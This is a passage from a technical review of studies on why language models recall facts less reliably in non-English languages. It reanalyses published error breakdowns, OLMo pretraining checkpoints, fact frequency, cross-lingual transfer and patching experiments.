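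| | Wang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors studied | Right in English, wrong in another language | All wrong answers in five languages | Not right in both languages of a pair |
| Models | Llama-2-7B, BLOOM-560M | Mainly Llama-3.2-3B | 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters |
| Prompt | Question without examples | Unfinished sentence without examples | Question after three examples |
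| Answer scored | Complete answer | Next token | Complete answer |
| Evidence for the stage | Average ranks at each layer | Top-ranked token at layer 21 | Translation of names |

### Sorting 100 questions

For every 100 of Lu and colleagues' questions asked in the five languages other than English, Llama-3.2-3B answers about 21 correctly. In another 17, the right English answer ranks first at layer 21 but the final answer is wrong. In the remaining 62, the final answer is wrong and the right English answer does not rank first at layer 21. Conversion therefore accounts for 17 of the 79 errors, or 22 per cent.

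The 62 probably include facts that the model also gets wrong in English. On the test set, it gets 39 per cent of facts wrong in English. If that rate holds for all the facts here, and the model gets the same facts wrong in the other languages, only about 40 of the 79 errors need a cross-lingual explanation.

Lu and colleagues do not report which group the other 39 errors belong to. They could all be among the 62, which would leave 23 recall failures and 17 conversion failures. But the model also loses the right answer after layer 21 in about 10 of 100 English test questions, which need no conversion. In another 28, the final answer is wrong and the right answer is not on top at layer 21. If the same facts fail in the same way in the other languages, 33 recall failures and 7 conversion failures remain.

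The logit lens adds more uncertainty. If it misses retrieved answers as often when the final answer is wrong as when it is right (24 per cent of the time), about 6 of the 62 belong with the conversion failures. The table shows how these assumptions change the result:

| Assumption | Lost in conversion | No right English answer found | Share lost in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' count | 17 | 62 | 22% |
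| Correcting for answers the lens misses | 23 | 56 | 29% |
| Removing facts wrong in English, all from the 62 | 17 | 23 | 43% |
| Making both of these changes | 23 | 17 | 56% |
| Removing facts wrong in English from both groups, as they fail in English | 7 | 33 | 16% |

These scenarios are rough, but they show that the same 2,385 answers are compatible with a conversion share between 16 and 56 per cent. Comparing each wrong answer with the model's English answer to the same question would narrow the range considerably.

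*INCLUDE-2.0* uses a filter of this kind, labeling a regional question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, score no better than chance on it in both English and the original language. This identifies questions that models in general cannot answer, but a single model may also lack facts that others have. To measure how much of one model's disagreement arises at each stage, researchers would have to apply the filter to that model alone.

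### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the conflict comes from which errors each study includes. Wang and colleagues included only facts that the model gets right in English, which excludes the facts it has not learned. Lu and colleagues count those as recall failures. Excluding them makes conversion failures a larger share of the remaining errors, even if the number of conversion failures stays the same. In the table above, this exclusion can raise the share from 22 to 43 per cent. Liu and colleagues' choice of inconsistent cases lowers the share, because Llama 3.1 8B answered nearly half of them incorrectly in both languages.

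Averages can also make recall look more successful than it is. Suppose the right English answer ranks first in three errors and 40th in seven. The average rank is about 28, which looks close to the top in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, yet the answer ranks first in only three of the ten errors. Wang and colleagues rely on average ranks and a few examples. Lu and colleagues' average curve for correct answers also doesn't show that the English answer was not on top at layer 21 in a quarter of cases.

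The prompts probably matter even more. Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 21 per cent of Lu and colleagues' non-English questions and 65 per cent of Liu and colleagues' questions. The second figure includes English and covers different facts and more languages, so the prompts do not explain the whole difference. But Lu and colleagues found that adding five examples to the prompt raised accuracy in every language, so many of the errors they sorted may occur only when a prompt lacks examples.

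Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show that the form of a prompt can matter greatly even within English. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the same invented facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had previously seen other facts in five different forms, and the other had seen them only as statements. After training, both completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the first copy was right 97.7 per cent of the time and the second was never right. The second copy had learned the facts but could not retrieve them from that form of prompt, a failure that could be mistaken for missing knowledge. An unfamiliar Korean sentence might have a similar effect, although Jang and colleagues did not test other languages.

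Some of Lu and colleagues' prompts may also have made recall look worse than it was. Their Japanese and Korean examples for animal classification are complete sentences meaning roughly "Elephants are biologically classified", so they don't prompt the model for the word "mammal". If all the prompts for this relation have the same form in these two languages, they could account for about 5 per cent of the errors. The Spanish example about the original language of the *Iliad* has the answer, "griego" (Greek), where the title should be.

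Scoring rules can miss factual errors or count correct facts as errors. A rule that checks only the first token would have missed BLOOM's error when it answered one of Wang and colleagues' Chinese questions with 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). A rule that requires the complete answer in the requested language rejects the right name if it is given in English. *PolyFact* reports such errors on KLAR and suggests that they are more likely for relations whose answers are proper nouns, such as manufacturers and owners. In these cases, the model fails to use the requested language but gets the fact right.

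The choice of languages matters too. From Lu and colleagues' test results, we can work out the share of errors in each language for which the right English answer was on top at layer 21:

| Language | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 8% |
| Korean | 13% |
| Chinese | 18% |
| French | 28% |
| Spanish | 36% |

Conversion succeeds more often in French and Spanish than in the other three languages, but it also accounts for a larger share of their errors. The model retrieves many more facts in French and Spanish, so it can lose more correct answers during conversion. A study of European languages would therefore tend to attribute a larger share of errors to conversion than a study of Japanese and Korean would.

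Chance may also decide whether a single answer is right or wrong. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They argue that a model's most likely answer is usually the same in both languages, but that the model is less confident outside the fact's original language. Suppose the right answer has a score of 4 and two wrong answers have scores of 2 and 1, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.84. Halving all the scores lowers this to 0.63, so a sampled answer is wrong 37 per cent of the time instead of 16, even though the right answer still ranks first.

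If lower confidence is the problem, combining many samples should bring the answers in different languages closer together, and it did. Piratla and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of the questions in ECLeKTic fit this pattern. Lower confidence is not a separate stage of failure, because weak recognition, retrieval or conversion could each cause it. It also cannot explain an error when the model always picks its top-ranked token, because a wrong answer must then have ranked above the right one. Still, the findings suggest that many failures in large models are a matter of degree, and that some questions would change category if researchers asked them again.

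### A repair does not show where the fault began

Each team supports its explanation with an intervention that improves accuracy. Lu and colleagues added a recall vector at layer 3, Liu and colleagues put an English name in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues bypassed the last layers. If each intervention fixed only the failures at its own stage, the success rates would help estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each stage.

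Lu and colleagues' results suggest that an early or a late intervention can correct many of the same errors. Average accuracy across the five languages was 20.1 per cent without an intervention, 31.5 per cent with the translation vector and 39.4 per cent with the recall vector. If the vectors corrected separate groups of errors, using both should have raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points, the sum of the two gains. It rose by only 21 points, to 41.2 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the combined version added the translation vector at a different layer and strength.

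A similar problem arose in research on editing facts in English. Researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact in a model, edited the weights there, and took a successful edit as support for the location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the strength of the causal tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer.

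Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well ROME edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where researchers usually edit this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect. Edits worked well at nearly every layer tested, including layers where the tracing effect was weak.

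Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so a strong change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They conclude that causal tracing and editing experiments test different things, not that causal tracing is wrong. Their study changed weights and used English, whereas the multilingual repairs change prompts or hidden states. The same reasoning applies, though, because a strong enough change towards the right answer may correct the output even when made at a layer that was functioning normally.

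Jang and colleagues found a related problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding a single vector to the last hidden state of a "- Capital of X:" prompt raised accuracy from 60 to 99 per cent. Accuracy still reached 94 per cent when they copied over the entire state from a successful prompt but removed that vector from the change. The vector was therefore sufficient to repair the answers but not necessary, so its effect does not establish that it was what the failing prompt lacked.

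### How a weak subject becomes a late error

A simple calculation shows how a fault at the subject's name can look like a failure of conversion. Suppose that the middle layers give "Ottawa" a lead of 4 over "Toronto" when the question names Canada in English. When it uses the Chinese name, 加拿大, they find fewer of the country's attributes and give "Ottawa" a lead of only 1. The late layers then favour the more common city name by 2 in either language:

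$$\text{English: } 4 - 2 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{Chinese: } 1 - 2 = -1$$

The model answers "Ottawa" in English and 多伦多 (Toronto) in Chinese. In the logit lens, "Ottawa" ranks first in the middle layers of both runs, so Lu and colleagues' method would classify the Chinese error as a conversion failure. But the late layers do the same thing in both languages, and only the subject differs.

Each of the three repairs would correct this error. Adding the English name would restore the lead of 4, a recall vector might raise the lead from 1 to 3, and bypassing the late layers would remove the push towards Toronto. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that adding an English name to the prompt improved the right answer's rank most clearly in the later layers.

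Sometimes an error has more than one cause. Suppose the late layers favour Toronto by 2 in Chinese but only by 0.5 in English. Giving the Chinese question the English subject would now correct the answer (4 − 2 = 2), and so would making the late layers behave as they do in English (1 − 0.5 = 0.5). Counting this error under both stages would make the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. A fair count needs one category for errors that a change at either stage would correct, and another for errors that require changes at both.

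### An experiment that could divide the blame

A better test would use one model and only facts it knows in English. It should answer each English question correctly in several phrasings and in most of ten or more samples, so that lucky guesses do not count. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* points out that a model may also answer a Persian question correctly because it learned the fact directly from Persian text or relied on shallow cues. To detect these cues, researchers could remove the subject from each question and drop the facts the model still gets right.

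They would then select questions that the model gets wrong in, say, Japanese, making sure that it can translate the answer into Japanese when asked. Into each failing run they would copy a hidden state from an English run, at one of three places. For the question about Thailand's religion, the patches could be:

| Place in the Japanese run | English source | What a right answer would suggest | Control |
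|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's last token, early layers | Thailand's religion | The Japanese name supplied too little information | Average difference between English and Japanese names of other countries |
| Last position, before the answer appears | Italy's religion | The relation arrived too weakly or in an unusable form | Italy's capital |
| Last position, after the answer appears | Thailand's religion | The late layers can convert a clear answer, so the main fault came earlier | Italy's religion |

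If patching a clear representation of "Buddhism" into the last patch location makes the model write 仏教, the layers after that location can produce the correct Japanese word when they receive the right answer. If the model still writes the wrong word, the error arises in those later layers.

This last patch is the hardest to interpret because an English state also encodes English as the output language, so the model may write "Buddhism" instead of the Japanese word. Researchers could correct for this by adding the average difference between Japanese and English states at that layer, calculated from other facts. They could also take the state from a Japanese question that has the same answer and that the model gets right, perhaps one about Cambodia. They would have to block attention to タイ after the patch, or the model could still draw on the original name.

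The controls separate the effect of a patch's content from the effect of patching in general. At the subject's name, patching in the average difference shows whether making a name look more English helps even without information about Thailand. In the last row, a patch from the question about Italy should produce the Japanese word for Catholicism. If it produces 仏教 instead, the patch has merely triggered recall of the original fact.

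Researchers should also apply the patches to questions that the model already answers correctly, to measure how often they cause new errors. Facts that the model gets wrong in English would be another useful control, because any improvement on them probably comes from better guessing. Copying states from the Japanese run into the English run would show whether the Japanese subject is weak enough to make the English answer wrong. Researchers could then repeat each patch at neighbouring layers, alone and in combination, to count the errors that either patch can correct and those that need several.

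### How close existing studies come

In the closest experiment so far, Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of patch from successful runs into failing ones: the state for the same sentence, the state for a different sentence, an average over successful runs, and the average difference between successful and failing runs. At the layer where content began to matter, patching in the state for a different sentence made the translation worse.

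Their experiment has most of the controls that a factual version would need. But the prompts supplied the content, and nearly all the patches were at the last position. They warn that such patches show what information a state makes available, but not necessarily where the model computed it.

Other 2026 studies cover other parts of the design. Kim and colleagues copied MLP and attention outputs between languages at every layer for two-step factual questions, but only at the colon that ends the prompt. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) describes patching at names and places, in both directions, between two versions of a problem when the model solves only one of them. This is close to the patching needed at the subject's name, but maths problems do not test factual recall. Gaber and colleagues cite a 2026 study that separates missing knowledge from knowledge that a model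 has encoded but cannot access, and finds that recall is the bottleneck. That distinction would help to select the facts, but it does not identify which step of recall fails.

Jang and colleagues come close to dividing the error clearly between stages, though only in English. When they copied the last state from "The capital of X is" into the failing "- Capital of X:" prompt, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 per cent. A state from a question about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1 per cent, so the patch did not need to contain the fact. A random vector of the same length had no effect, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name. But the name was the same in both prompts, so the model probably represented it similarly in each. A Japanese question changes both the name and the form of the request, so a patch at the name could have a much larger effect.

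## When during pretraining do a model's answers begin to agree across languages?

When a finished model answers a question correctly in both English and Arabic, its answers do not show whether it learned the fact separately in each language or transferred it from one to the other. Some researchers therefore test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu and colleagues studied OLMo-7B, whose checkpoints and mostly English training text, Dolma, are public. They tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, by which point the model had been trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. They asked each checkpoint about 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages. Each question followed three worked examples, and they counted an answer as correct if its first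 ten tokens contained the expected name.

Accuracy in English reached about 80 per cent by step 50,000 (209 billion tokens) and hardly rose after that. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off at much lower accuracy, typically before step 2,000, while French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving. Script seemed to matter more than language family. Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, levelled off early, while Turkish, which is unrelated but uses Latin letters, kept improving. However, Dolma contains far more text in some languages than in others, and the study does not separate this from the effect of script.

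### Why consistency follows accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured consistency with English by the overlap of correct answers. In every language, the overlap rose and levelled off along with that language's accuracy. Their explanation is that the model can almost always recall a fact in English if it can recall it in another language, so accuracy in the weaker language limits the overlap.

The measure itself produces much of this pattern, since the overlap can rise simply because the model gets better at the weaker language. The overlap can be no higher than the accuracy in that language divided by the accuracy in English. Accuracy in English hardly changes after step 50,000, so from then on this limit can rise only if accuracy in the other language does. At the last checkpoint, OLMo answered 17.5 per cent of the questions correctly in Arabic and about 82 per cent in English. The overlap could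 therefore be at most 0.21, and we would expect 0.17 even if success in Arabic had nothing to do with success in English. The Arabic curve would look almost the same whether or not the two languages shared any knowledge. The range is wider for French, where accuracy was about 60 per cent. The overlap would be 0.53 if success in the two languages were unrelated, and 0.74 if the model also answered correctly in English every question it answered correctly in French.

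The claim that a fact recalled in another language is "almost always" recalled in English needs a similar baseline. If the model is right 82 per cent of the time in English, about 82 per cent of the facts it recalls correctly in Arabic would also be correct in English by chance.

Comparing two weak languages avoids the low ceiling on overlap. Japanese and Korean had accuracies of about 18 and 20 per cent, so their overlap could have been as high as 0.92. When Liu and colleagues compared all pairs of languages, they found little overlap between most languages with different scripts. The overlap was higher among Latin-script languages and kept growing during training, while the average over all pairs levelled off early. Some of this difference still comes from accuracy, because French and Spanish would have an overlap of about 0.4 even if their knowledge were unrelated, compared with only 0.1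 for Japanese and Korean.

### How often the model had read each fact

To explain which facts OLMo learned, the researchers estimated how often each one occurs in Dolma by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its object, such as 法国 (France) and 巴黎 (Paris) for Chinese. A document can mention both without saying that Paris is the capital of France, but this is a common way to approximate a fact's frequency.

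At the last checkpoint, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer across the 12 languages. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 but reached 0.95 by step 30,000, after about 125 billion tokens. Some of the delay may arise because the counts cover all of Dolma. By step 5,000, OLMo had processed only about 1 per cent of the tokens it would process by step 400,000, so a fact that appeared in 100 documents over the longer period would have come up about once by step 5,000.

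*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reconstructs the order of OLMo models' training data and examines when a simple linear function can turn a model's representation of a relation's subject into that of its object. Relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together often enough were very likely to have such a function, even early in training. This suggests that whether a relation has one depends on how often its facts have appeared in training, rather than on how long the model has trained.

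The correlation of 0.93 overstates how well frequency predicts whether OLMo will recall a particular fact. It compares groups of facts with similar counts, and averaging hides the differences within each group. Suppose recall rises steadily from 10 per cent in the rarest group to 90 per cent in the most frequent one. The correlation across groups would be close to perfect, but for a fact in the middle group, frequency would predict recall no better than chance. The correlation also pools the languages, and English has both higher counts and higher accuracy than most of the others. However, the researchers found the same upward trend within each language. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

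### Can frequency predict a single answer?

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict from frequency alone whether the model would answer correctly about each fact. They predicted a correct answer for facts at or above a frequency threshold and a wrong answer for facts below it, using the threshold that worked best for each language. The predictions were right for 60 to 84 per cent of facts, depending on the language, with the lowest figures for Spanish, Catalan, French and Turkish (60 to 64 per cent). The researchers suggest that transfer from English helps the model recall rarer facts in Latin-script languages, which makes frequency less reliable for predicting their answers.

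But these figures also need a baseline. OLMo gets most Arabic questions wrong, so always predicting a wrong answer would be right 82.5 per cent of the time. The researchers published a full breakdown of the predictions after removing facts whose subject and object have the same spelling in another of the 12 languages. From this we can work out how much the threshold adds:

| Language | Threshold (documents) | OLMo's accuracy | Predictions right with threshold | Right with the same prediction for every fact | Correct answers below threshold |
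|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3,485 | 17.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 209 of 210 |
| Greek | 483 | 16.6% | 83.5% | 83.4% | 190 of 194 |
| Japanese | 352 | 18.4% | 81.8% | 81.6% | 212 of 220 |
| Korean | 402 | 20.0% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 238 of 239 |
| Ukrainian | 219 | 22.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 238 of 241 |
| Chinese | 502 | 26.3% | 74.6% | 73.7% | 296 of 313 |
| Russian | 201 | 31.0% | 70.2% | 69.0% | 319 of 336 |
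| Turkish | 3,068 | 37.5% | 63.6% | 62.5% | 369 of 396 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 40.4% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 359 of 384 |
| Spanish | 5 | 53.3% | 58.5% | 53.3% | 106 of 497 |
| French | 19 | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.4% | 134 of 570 |
| English | 108 | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 7 of 747 |

In ten of the languages, the threshold adds about a percentage point or less. The figures for French and Spanish are low mainly because OLMo's accuracy in those languages is closer to 50 per cent, so any constant prediction is right less often. The threshold helps most in Spanish, where it adds 5 points.

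Frequency still matters. OLMo answered correctly for 17 of the 21 Russian facts above the threshold (81 per cent) and for 30 per cent of those below it. The threshold adds so little because only 21 of the 1,084 Russian facts are above it.

### Correct answers about rare facts

The researchers then looked at facts that OLMo recalled correctly even though they were below the threshold for their language. Many belonged to relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion. Languages with non-Latin scripts also had some of these facts for musical instruments and manufacturers, while Latin-script languages had them in more relations, including citizenship.

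Liu and colleagues conclude that OLMo learns facts in two ways. The main way is through repeated exposure, so the more often the model reads a fact in a language, the more likely it is to recall it in that language. The model also transfers facts between languages, mostly from English, but the researchers consider this transfer limited in scale and largely confined to relations involving named entities. For example, a model could learn Thailand's religion from English text and give it in Arabic after hardly ever reading it in Arabic.

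They also point out that in Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model already answered more than 60 per cent of these questions correctly by step 20,000. Accuracy rose more gradually in Spanish. In Ukrainian, it soon followed almost the same curve as in Russian, so some Ukrainian answers may depend on transfer from Russian, not English. The researchers' most direct evidence is that the hidden states for these questions were closer to their English counterparts than the hidden states for rare facts the model got wrong were to theirs.

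These answers are too common to fit easily with a minor role for transfer. Outside English, they make up 2,670 of the 3,600 correct answers in the table, and more than 90 per cent in nine of the 11 languages. If they all came from transfer, it would account for most correct answers in those nine languages.

Many of them may not come from transfer, because the threshold defines "rare" poorly. The best threshold is roughly the point where a correct answer becomes more likely than a wrong one, and that point can be very high in a language the model handles badly. An Arabic fact in 3,000 documents would count as rare, although the model could have learned it directly from Arabic text.

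The timing is also weak evidence for transfer. The researchers selected these facts because the model got them right at step 400,000, so the curve for these facts has to end at 100 per cent. In Arabic, the selected facts include all but one of the model's correct answers, so the curve shows when the model learned to answer in Arabic, wherever the knowledge came from.

Knowing that a fact is common in English also doesn't help much in predicting whether OLMo will get it right in Arabic. In the table's data, 98 per cent of the English facts are above the English threshold, so nearly every rare Arabic fact has a common English counterpart, including the ones OLMo gets wrong. A better test would compare facts that are equally rare in Arabic but differ in how common they are in English.

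### Guessing from a short list

A model can often guess the right continent without knowing the fact. Continent and religion account for 337 of the 1,197 facts. If a quarter of the continent questions share one answer and half of the religion questions share another, a model that always gave the most common answer for each type would get about 115 of the 337 right. That is more than half the number OLMo gets right in Arabic.

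Guessing would also explain why OLMo almost never gave the right birthplace in Arabic. Birthplaces are named entities, which the researchers say should transfer easily, but there are too many cities for guessing to work often. This isn't conclusive, because the people in these questions are probably less well known than the countries in the continent questions, and so harder to recall.

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. They tested it on translating single words, with five examples in each prompt, which may have made guessing easier. Copying a word from the examples became more common until the model had read 6.7 billion tokens, when it accounted for about a third of all outputs. Correct translations that shared no tokens with the original word first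 appeared at around 11 billion tokens.

In OLMo's training, these points correspond to about steps 1,600 and 2,600. Arabic had typically levelled off by step 2,000. If OLMo developed at a similar pace, copying could explain some of its earliest correct answers in Arabic, provided the examples came from the same relation as the question. For instance, an example that ends in the Arabic word for "Africa" contains the right answer to many other continent questions. The two models differ in size, data and task, so this is only a possibility. Testing OLMo with examples that never contain the right answer would show whether copying played a role.

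If accuracy in Arabic levelled off before step 2,000, but at step 20,000 the model still got wrong up to 40 per cent of the questions it eventually answered correctly, it must have been gaining some correct answers while losing others. A model that guesses would do this, and so would one that learns and forgets facts, as *LMEnt* (2025) reports happening during pretraining.

### Shared spelling

"France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in French and English, so English text can teach a model a fact it then recalls in French. Liu and colleagues checked how often this could explain the correct answers about rare facts. Only 12 per cent of these facts in French had the same object name as in English, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in Spanish, Catalan and Turkish and none in the other seven languages. They conclude that the transfer depends on deeper links between the languages, not simply on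 matching words.

The result is convincing for Arabic and Korean, where identical spelling is practically impossible. For French and Spanish, it follows largely from how the researchers counted frequency. If a fact's names are spelled the same in English, English documents count towards its frequency in French, so the fact is unlikely to be rare. Most of the facts outside the group of correctly recalled rare ones were frequent. Among them, facts with the same object name as in English were more common, at 23 per cent in Spanish and 31 per cent in French. When the model recalled one of these facts in English, it usually recalled it in the Latin-script languages too.

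The check also counts only exact matches, so it misses partial ones such as "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish, which share tokens with "Bulgaria". Körner and colleagues' model first learned words whose translations shared all their tokens, and it learned those with partial overlap earlier and faster than those with none. Qi and colleagues similarly found that factual answers agree more between languages that share more vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.60 in LLaMA-7B and 0.69 in BLOOM-7.1B.

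### Errors in the frequency count

A fact may also look rare only because the search missed mentions of it. Turkish and Russian add endings to names, so a search for the basic form can overlook many mentions. The same thing can also have several names. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* had to search for five variants of the word for "physics" in its Persian experiment.

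That experiment also shows that a model can learn a fact without reading its subject and object in the same sentence. The researchers took an English model with 572 million parameters and trained it further on several versions of a Persian corpus. For each of 500 facts, the model had to choose between the right answer and four similar but wrong ones:

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
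|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete corpus | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and object | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that contains the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 47.2% |

Removing the sentences with both names lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 14.2 points for removing every sentence that mentions the subject. Liu and colleagues counted whole documents rather than sentences, which should capture some of this indirect evidence but would still miss facts that the model learned by combining separate documents.

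The opposite error is also possible. "France" and "Paris" appear together in many documents that don't mention capitals, which would make facts look more common than they are and could hide some cases of transfer.

### Testing the two routes by changing the training text

The Persian experiment supports the first route, learning from text in the language of the question. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the sentences about the subjects, but not when they removed a similar amount of unrelated text.

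It also gives better evidence of transfer than the OLMo study does, because the model never saw the subjects in Persian during training. The model answered correctly in Persian for 39.9 per cent of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 per cent of those it did not. Before any Persian training, the figures were 27.5 and 24.1 per cent, so differences in how easy the facts are don't fully explain the later gap. Facts whose subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text hardly transferred, while accuracy was 46 to 51 per cent for those whose subjects appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. The OLMo study could not isolate this link with English frequency.

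Guessing inflated the results here too. When the wrong options were random answers to other questions about the same relation, accuracy on the facts the model knew in English rose from 39.9 to 49.9 per cent.

Gaber and colleagues controlled exposure more precisely by inventing 2,048 facts, such as which company sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted each one 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages and trained new models on the result. For language $A$, they then fitted the equation

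$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the number of times the model met a fact in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of meeting a fact in the other language compared with meeting it in $A$. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9 per cent for English and Arabic and 1.9 per cent for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters. At 0.9 per cent, 1,000 encounters in one language are worth about nine in the other. With 7 billion parameters, the size of OLMo, the value for English and Arabic was 5.9 per cent.

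These results fit the view that transfer is limited, but they may understate transfer for famous subjects. A model can learn from many kinds of text that تايلاند and "Thailand" are the same country, but an invented company has no such history in either language. English text also mentions some real facts far more than 1,000 times, though it is unclear how much the extra mentions would add, because each one helps less than the last.

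### More balanced models and the stages of recall

OLMo's early plateau in Arabic might be typical of models trained mostly on English. There appears to be no comparable study of factual recall in a model with a more even mix of languages, partly because few developers release both checkpoints and training text. Studies of more multilingual models have tracked other abilities. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) follows BLOOM, which has 46 languages, but tests logical inference and part-of-speech labelling at no more than eight checkpoints per model. *When Meanings Meet* tests concept translation in EuroLLM. Körner and colleagues also tested translation, using training text that was half English and half divided equally among eight other languages. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks facts across 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3, but compares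 tasks instead of languages.

Results from a single model may also not hold for others of the same kind. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) describes small models trained from scratch on invented facts in two artificial languages. One eventually answered every question about facts it had seen only in the other language, while another never reached that level.

Liu and colleagues scored only the model's final answers, so their curves don't show where the forward pass fails at each checkpoint. Accuracy in Arabic might level off because OLMo stops getting better at recognising Arabic names, or because it retrieves more facts but cannot put them into Arabic. Applying the logit lens to the same questions at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations. If the right English answer appeared in the middle layers for more and more Arabic questions while accuracy in Arabic stayed flat,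 the likely cause would be a failure to convert answers into Arabic. Körner and colleagues have already used the lens across checkpoints to study word translation.

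## Does a shared internal space form first, and does agreement follow from it?

If a shared space makes answers agree, the hidden states for the same question in English and Arabic should become similar before the answers begin to match. Making the states more similar should also make more answers match. But the similarity could instead result from agreement. A model that has learned a fact separately in each language may have similar hidden states for the two questions because both states contain the same answer.

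### Similar hidden states in OLMo

Liu and colleagues tracked this similarity across OLMo-7B's checkpoints for facts that were rare in the language of the question. For each question, they computed the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and the corresponding state for the English version, then averaged it over all layers. They compared the rare facts that the model recalled at step 400,000 with those it got wrong.

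The facts the model recalled and the facts it got wrong started out about equally similar to their English versions. After about 50,000 steps, the recalled facts were clearly closer, and the gap lasted. It was small only in Ukrainian, where transfer may come from Russian instead. The facts the model got wrong also kept moving closer to their English versions, but the model still did not learn them. Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment helps transfer but doesn't guarantee recall, which also requires abilities such as understanding and writing the language.

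The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that similarity comes first. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model already answered most of the recalled group correctly by step 20,000, well before the similarity gap became clear. A smaller gap may have existed earlier, but nothing in the curves suggests that similarity came before correct answers.

The researchers measured similarity at the last token. KLAR questions end in "The answer is:", so this is where the model forms its answer. If it has found "Africa" in both languages, the two hidden states should be similar for that reason alone. The groups also contain different kinds of question, since many of the recalled facts concern continents and religions. Comparing facts within one relation, using the hidden states at the subject's name, would better test whether alignment helps the model recall them.

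### When hidden states become interchangeable

Hidden states that are similar across languages may not be usable in another language. *When Meanings Meet* tests directly whether they are by repeating the word-translation patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion of the model's 4 trillion training tokens.

In one example, the model has to translate the French "triomphe" into English. The researchers patch in an average of hidden states from prompts that translate "curtain" between other languages, such as from Finnish to Polish. The patch succeeds if the model writes "curtain" in English. The researchers tested 256 pairs of nouns, with English, Chinese and Russian as the output languages.

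The patches worked early in training. For most language pairs, they produced the right word at least about as often as ordinary translation, although many outputs from the first two checkpoints were gibberish. They helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. This order matches each language's share of the training data, which was half English for most of training, 3 to 4 per cent Chinese and 2 to 3 per cent Russian. The input language mattered much less, as expected if the patch replaces most of the information the model has taken from the input word.

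EuroLLM does not seem to have first built a separate English space that other languages later joined. The researchers also took hidden states from prompts that only copied an English word. These had an early advantage when the output was English, but for Chinese and Russian output, the average over other languages worked as well or better from the start. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on much less text in other languages, the English states generally worked better, especially early in training, and the mixed-language average improved as training went on.

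The results do not show whether the shared space forms before agreement on facts. By 48 billion tokens, or about step 11,500, OLMo-7B's accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean had already levelled off. If EuroLLM developed at a similar pace, its first checkpoint is too late to show which came first. Word translation also does not test factual recall.

Some of the apparent gains came from a change in which meaning the model chose, or from less copying, rather than from better translation. The French "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "attorney", but the dataset accepted only "attorney". Patching switched the model from "avocado" to "attorney", probably because averaging over many languages keeps the meaning they share. It also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English when the expected answer was "tower".

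### Does parallel text create the shared space?

EuroLLM's ordinary translation improved in the last tenth of training, especially for Russian, Polish, Finnish and Estonian. In this phase, the parallel text (the same content in several languages) no longer always included English. The study suggests that this helped align the languages, but the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9 to 34 per cent at the same time.

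In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish to isolate the effect of parallel text. Translated sentence pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the text, depending on the model.

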